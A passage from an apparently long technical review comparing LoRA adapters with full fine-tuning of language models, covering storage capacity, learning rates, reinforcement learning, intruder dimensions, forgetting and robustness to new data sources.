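| LoRA, rank 1, all layers | 12,288 | 2.39 | 29,000 |

Full fine-tuning stored more information per trained parameter, as well as more in total. Rank-1 adapters on a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, stored about 2 bits per trained parameter, and this was still rising when training stopped. The estimate Thinking Machines used is therefore about right, at least for small models.

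In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) had already tested LoRA on far more data than an adapter can hold. They continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code, after searching for the best learning rate for each method. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% and rank-256 LoRA solved 22.4%. Full fine-tuning had reached 21.8% after only 4 billion tokens, so LoRA needed about five times as much data to reach a similar score. When they trained on mathematical web pages instead, the best GSM8K scores were 29.3% for full fine-tuning and 20.3% for LoRA.

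These results fit an estimate of how much information the parameters can store. At 2 bits per parameter, the roughly 640 million parameters of a rank-256 adapter on this model can hold about 1.3 billion bits, or about 6% of the 20 billion bits in the data. The full model could hold about 70%.

The token count explains the results less well when the dataset is smaller. Biderman and colleagues also trained the model on 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. By the same arithmetic, a rank-64 adapter could store that dataset four times over. Yet after four passes, rank 64 scored 41.7% on HumanEval, and rank 256 was needed to reach 49.8%, which matched full fine-tuning's best of 49.7%. Rank 64 came within two points of full fine-tuning on maths questions, and even lower ranks matched it on a general mixture of instructions and conversations. The gap on code is probably due partly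 to the difficulty of code for a model trained mostly on English, which the token count leaves out.

However, continued pretraining doesn't always require updating every weight. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continues the pretraining of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, and tests it on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about events before and after its original training data ended. The lowest-rank adapters scored slightly below full training, and the higher-rank ones matched or slightly exceeded it. Whether an adapter is enough depends on its size and on how much new information there is.

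### Batch size, placement and learning rate

LoRA can do worse than full fine-tuning even when it has enough capacity for the dataset. Thinking Machines trained on 10,000 reasoning examples, few enough for any of the larger adapters to fit, and found that LoRA lagged behind full fine-tuning when each training step used a large batch of examples. The lag grew with the batch size, and raising the rank didn't help. They suspect the cause is that LoRA writes its update as a product of two matrices, which makes training behave differently from changing W directly. Both methods did best with small batches, so the lag may matter little in practice.

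Where the adapter goes matters more. The original LoRA recipe adapted only the attention matrices, but most of a model's weights are in its MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 (0.25 billion parameters) learned clearly more slowly than an MLP-only adapter of rank 128 (0.24 billion). Adding attention to the MLP adapter did not help further. Tan and colleagues found that an MLP adapter stored 50% more random-sequence data than an attention adapter of the same size. On Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, it stored more than four times as much, although the attention adapter there was sensitive to the learning rate.

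Xu and Zhang applied their masks and LoRA baseline only to attention matrices, so part of the drop they saw on the full MultiRC set may come from the location of the trainable weights as well as their small number.

Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning (the fitted ratio was 9.8), but Thinking Machines can't explain why. By a rough derivation, the ratio should be the model's width divided by 2α, or 64 for a model 4,096 wide with their α of 32.

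They can explain why the best rate hardly depends on the rank. LoRA's product can be written as a sum of r simpler matrices, one for each column of B and the matching row of A:

(α/r) BA = α × (1/r) Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ

All r terms start with bᵢ at zero and aᵢ random, so the first training step changes each by the same expected amount. The factor 1/r turns their sum into an average, which doesn't grow with r. The best learning rate changed by a factor of less than two between rank 4 and rank 512.

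### How much information reinforcement learning supplies

Thinking Machines used RL to train Llama 3.1 on two sets of maths problems and Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder set. With the best learning rate for each method, LoRA, even at rank 1, had almost the same training curves as full fine-tuning. They had expected this from their estimate of how much information RL provides.

In the policy-gradient RL they used, the update from one attempt is the direction that would make that attempt more probable, multiplied by the advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward for that problem. Because the model wrote the attempt itself, only the advantage carries information about the reward rule. If answers are graded simply as right or wrong, that is at most about one bit per attempt.

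Thinking Machines' run on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. Those 320,000 attempts could supply at most about 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 has 3 million parameters and, at 2 bits each, could hold nearly 20 times as much. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million attempts, and they predict that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce its results too.

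The count applies only to policy-gradient methods, since a method that also learned to predict its environment could extract far more information from each attempt. It is also an upper limit, because a right-or-wrong reward carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, each reward carries 0.47 bits, and if it never succeeds, the rewards carry no information. Morris and colleagues recovered most of RL's gain with 208-bit updates, which suggests that the useful amount of information is far smaller than the limit.

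Tan and colleagues tested the one-bit argument by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B on questions about made-up personnel records. A few questions asked for a random code that appeared only as the training answer. SFT trains on every token of that answer, while RL, here GRPO, rewards the model for the code only if it happens to guess it. Both methods trained the model to answer ordinary questions perfectly. The SFT model stored 92% of the bits in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones, and the GRPO model stored none. Even for the two-digit codes that appeared most often, at most ten of the GRPO model's 1,536 guesses were right.

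GRPO did store some information about answers the model already tended to give. On three-digit addition, both methods scored about 94% to 95%. Measured against models trained on other sums, SFT stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. A rewarded attempt contains the whole answer, so repeating it many times can store it in the weights. Still, 57 bits is very little compared with the 48,000 rewards the model received.

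Token-by-token teaching doesn't always require a large update, either. In *SRPO* (2026), a model learns from its own attempts with a target for every token, which gives it much more than one bit of information per attempt. A rank-128 LoRA still reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's score on AIME 2024. *SRPO* contrasts this with earlier work in which LoRA fell 13% behind after SFT on a large dataset. Like TinyLoRA's weakness under SFT, this difference suggests that unfamiliar text is what uses up a small update's capacity.

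### When capacity is not enough

Hugging Face reproduced the rank-1 result in the documentation for its training library, TRL. It ran 500 steps of RL on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, using a learning rate of 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning. The two reward curves matched, but they show rewards on the training problems, so the models may not do equally well on new ones.

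An independent test in November 2026 gave less clear-cut results. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, ran GRPO on Qwen3-8B with 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems. Rank-1 LoRA scored 79.3%, rank-8 LoRA 78.1% and full fine-tuning 77.3%. These scores are effectively level, because full fine-tuning varied by about 7.5 points between seeds. But rank-128 LoRA scored only 4.7%. The table gives the accuracy for three ranks and three batch sizes, each after one pass over the data.

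| LoRA rank | Batch of 64 (674 steps) | Batch of 128 (337 steps) | Batch of 256 (168 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

Rank 256 has more capacity than rank 8, so a lack of capacity didn't cause its failure. Thinking Machines trained the same base model at rank 128 without any collapse, choosing the learning rate separately for each rank. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate, schedule and training length for every rank, and they acknowledge that tuning each rank could move the point of collapse. Most likely, high-rank LoRA can work in RL but collapses more easily. A low rank is the better choice for anyone who can't tune these settings, and by the information count it is enough.

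Kazakov and Javat also tried two relatives of LoRA. DoRA separates the size of each column of the matrix from its direction, and QuanTA builds the update from a chain of small arrays, so it can have a high rank with few parameters. Both reached 84.0% in one run, but over three seeds DoRA averaged 74.4% and QuanTA 75.1%, not clearly different from the 73.2% for full fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning beat ordinary LoRA in their experiment on logic puzzles, solving 19.1% of unseen puzzles against 11.8% for rank-8 LoRA. This was a single run with one pass over 10,000 puzzles. LoRA also did worse on the training puzzles (3.3% against 9.8%), so it had probably learned more slowly and might have caught up with more training. Slower learning is still a reason to train every weight when the budget is fixed.

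Kazakov and Javat's other two base models, Llama 3.1 and Apertus, stayed below 4% on the hard maths problems with every adapter. When a model almost never answers correctly, its rewards carry almost no information, and no choice of trainable weights can make up for that.

### Equal tuning

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (October 2026), Alderete, Betageri and colleagues at the company Fiddler AI compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. They trained models of about 400 million weights to judge whether a user's request to a chatbot is safe, using 29,095 examples and 15 random seeds for most conditions. They decided in advance to count the methods as equivalent if they differed by less than two points in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe requests and the accuracy on unsafe ones.

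Their main test used an encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once and is common in classification. They set the learning rates beforehand, at 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning, following the ten-to-one ratio that Biderman and colleagues had found. Full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, a gap of 2.06 points. The 90% confidence interval for the gap, from 1.17 to 2.95 points, excluded zero but included values on both sides of the two-point limit, so the test was inconclusive.

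They then tried both methods at six learning rates and compared the results on separate validation data. Both did best at a quarter of the preset rate. Using the preset rate instead lowered full fine-tuning's score by 0.2 points and LoRA's by 3.4. In 15 new runs each at the better rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, which passed the test for equivalence.

| Model and training | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
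|---|---|---|
| Encoder, preset learning rates | 82.57% | 84.63% |
| Encoder, tuned learning rates | 84.45% | 84.07% |
| Decoder giving a verdict, preset rates | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Decoder giving a verdict and a reason, preset rates | 82.69% | 82.60% |

So the ten-to-one ratio held, but both learning rates were too high, which hurt LoRA much more. A difference in LoRA's scale factor may explain this. Biderman and colleagues multiplied the product BA by 2, while Alderete and colleagues multiplied it by 16. According to Thinking Machines' analysis, the size of the early updates is proportional to this factor times the learning rate, so the same learning rate produces early steps about eight times as large in Alderete and colleagues' set-up.

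The last two rows come from a decoder, a model that writes text from left to right. Adding a one-sentence reason after the verdict raised LoRA's score by 4.0 points and closed the gap. The model writes the reason after the verdict, so the reason can only help through training. If LoRA's problem had been too little capacity, longer targets should have made it worse. A fixed sentence of the same length didn't help, and reasons taken from other requests gave part of the benefit. Alderete and colleagues didn't tune the decoder's learning rates, and halving LoRA's rate without the reason raised its score by 1.7 points, so some of the 4.0 may again be a tuning effect.

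The task is narrow and the models are small, but for test score, this is the best-controlled evidence that updating every weight is unnecessary. It also shows that a slightly wrong learning rate can easily lead to the opposite conclusion.

### Learning less and forgetting less

Biderman and colleagues also measured how much their models had forgotten, using the average score on three tests of common sense and school science unrelated to the new training. The learning columns below give the best score reached during training, on HumanEval for code and GSM8K for maths. The retention columns come from particular checkpoints, mostly late in training, so the learning and retention scores in a row don't always come from the same model.

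| Training data | Learning, full | Learning, LoRA rank 256 | Retention, full | Retention, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Maths, up to 20 billion tokens | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Code questions and answers | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Maths questions and answers | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

A model that changes less will forget less, so retention scores should be compared at the same amount of learning. On code questions, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and kept more of the old abilities. On maths, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting, or the two were about equal. Maths training caused less forgetting in general, perhaps because the mathematical web pages are mostly English prose, like the original pretraining data.

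Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA on the code questions with full fine-tuning that used one of two standard remedies for overfitting. Full fine-tuning with attention dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention layers, learned and forgot about as much as plain full fine-tuning. The same was true with weight decay, until long training made the results worse. Neither remedy tests the distance penalty, because weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, not towards their pretrained values.

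LoRA also kept the model's answers more varied than full fine-tuning did. Among 50 solutions sampled for each programming problem, the base model produced the most distinct solutions, LoRA produced fewer, and full fine-tuning produced the fewest.

These results concern the strictest sense of "necessary", in which a restricted method has to produce the same kind of model as full fine-tuning. LoRA doesn't, but on code the difference is in its favour because the model keeps more of its other abilities. This matters little to someone who only wants a specialist, but someone who wants a general assistant that also writes code might prefer LoRA even if it scores slightly lower.

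### Intruder dimensions

Equal scores can also hide different changes inside the weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Reece Shuttleworth and colleagues at MIT give the name "intruder dimensions" to the strong new directions that LoRA adds to a weight matrix. They find them in three steps:

1. Take the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning.
2. Take the ten strongest directions of the fine-tuned matrix.
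3. Compare each with every pretrained direction, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). If the highest similarity is below a threshold, count the direction as an intruder.

A direction can differ from every pretrained direction, even though the pretrained directions together span the whole space, because it can combine a small amount of each. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all 4,096 pretrained directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each one.

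Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders in Llama 2 models fine-tuned with LoRA at ranks up to 256, and in RoBERTa models at ranks up to 16. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, and instead made small adjustments to existing directions. A LoRA of rank 2,048 behaved like full fine-tuning, which suggests that low rank causes the intruders. A low-rank update must concentrate its strength in a few directions, and if one of these is strong enough, it outranks the pretrained ones.

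*The Intruder Threshold* uses this to predict how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. The prediction was within a factor of two on 82% of layers, although real intruders tended to appear somewhat earlier than predicted. Layers predicted to be over the threshold accounted for up to 240 times as much forgetting as those under it. Limiting the strength of the update in each layer cut forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model, without hurting task performance. In *VeFA* (2025), from another team, LoRA also produced intruders on all six GLUE tasks tested, with more on three tasks where training had started from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI.

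Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders cause forgetting. In RoBERTa models trained at several learning rates, the number of intruders correlated strongly with forgetting (rank correlation 0.97) but not significantly with test accuracy. The correlation with forgetting was weaker in Llama 2, at 0.59. The researchers then weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix of a trained model. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths questions, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening a pretrained direction of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the effect is specific to intruders.

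This is good evidence that intruders cause much of LoRA's forgetting. But they can't explain forgetting in full fine-tuning, which has no intruders and usually forgets more than LoRA. In these experiments, it forgot more even when both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task. The many small changes that full fine-tuning makes must cause forgetting in some other way.

LoRA forgets more than full fine-tuning under some conditions. One is a high learning rate, which produces many intruders without improving test accuracy. Another is a poorly chosen scale α. Fixing α at 8 for every rank gave the same accuracy as setting it to twice the rank, but produced more intruders and more forgetting.

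The difference is most likely to matter in practice when a model is fine-tuned repeatedly. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the LoRA update into the weights after each task and starting a new adapter. LoRA and full fine-tuning had the same accuracy after the first task. By the end, LoRA had lost much more of its performance on the earlier tasks, especially at the lowest ranks, because each task had added its own intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning had kept the pretrained structure. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task rather than merging them all into one model.

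Biderman and colleagues also found that capturing 90% of the variation in the updates from full fine-tuning on code took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA. Adding small random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar pattern, so this result doesn't prove that low-rank updates miss something. The researchers accept that a good low-rank solution may exist even though full fine-tuning doesn't find it.

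Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, analyse a simplified mathematical model in which a single attention layer learns one task from plentiful data and then a related task from little data through a rank-1 update. They generate the data themselves, so they know the true update and can measure how closely the direction of the learned update matches it. In some conditions, a low test error and a close match to the true update don't go together, which they attribute to memorisation of the pretraining data.

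### Data from a different source

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compares full fine-tuning of image models with linear probing, which trains only a new final layer, on ten pairs of datasets. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on new images from the training source (85% to 83%), but linear probing was more accurate on images from a different source, such as sketches instead of photographs (66% to 59%).

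They explain this with a small linear model. In a two-input version, suppose the true answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the pretrained model computes the feature x₁ + x₂, which only needs to be doubled. A new final layer multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 1. All the training data have x₂ = 0, so they determine only the coefficient of x₁.

Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and learns v = 2, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning also changes the feature. Training increases v and the weight on x₁ together until both equal √2 ≈ 1.41 and their product is 2. The weight on x₂ never receives a gradient and stays at 1, so the model now predicts 2x₁ + 1.41x₂. Its training error is zero, but if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it predicts 1.41 instead of 2, because fine-tuning distorted the feature by changing only the part that the training data used.

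This happens because the final layer starts out wrong, so the features change while it learns. Kumar and colleagues propose training the final layer first and then all the weights. In the example, v would already be 2 when full fine-tuning began, so the error would be zero and no weights would change. On their ten datasets, this order gave about 1% higher accuracy than full fine-tuning on data from the training source and about 10% higher on data from other sources. The advantage of linear probing depended on good pretrained features and a large change of source. When the features were poorer, or the new images were close to the training images, full fine-tuning could do better on both the training source and the other sources.

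Later results don't all agree. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven ways of fine-tuning on six kinds of image, including sketches and infographics. On images from other sources, full fine-tuning had the highest accuracy (73%) and linear probing the lowest (61%), with little difference among the partial methods in between. In *LARGO* (2025), where a model answered questions about pictures, the two-step remedy didn't help. Plain LoRA scored 64.9% on the training source and 40.8% on five others, and training the final layer first gave 64.2% and 40.4%.

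The mechanism should often be weaker for language models, because a model that answers in words reuses its pretrained output layer instead of learning a final layer from scratch. Masks and LoRA change the features too, so the case for linear probing doesn't carry over to them. Child-Tuning's fixed mask preserved features that helped on other tasks, but it hardly reduced the drop in performance when the source of the data changed.

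Alderete and colleagues' safety classifiers are the closest test for language. At the preset learning rates, the encoder scored 69.6% after full fine-tuning and 63.8% after LoRA on a set of made-up requests, many of them disguised to get past safety filters. The fully fine-tuned encoder also wrongly flagged fewer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, 27% against 38%. LoRA's learning rate was too high in these runs, so the difference may shrink if the rate is tuned. Both versions did far worse than an 8-billion-weight model with no safety fine-tuning, which Alderete and colleagues prompted to classify the requests. That model scored 77.7% on the disguised requests and flagged 2.6% of the harmless ones, although it scored below every fine-tuned model on the original test set.
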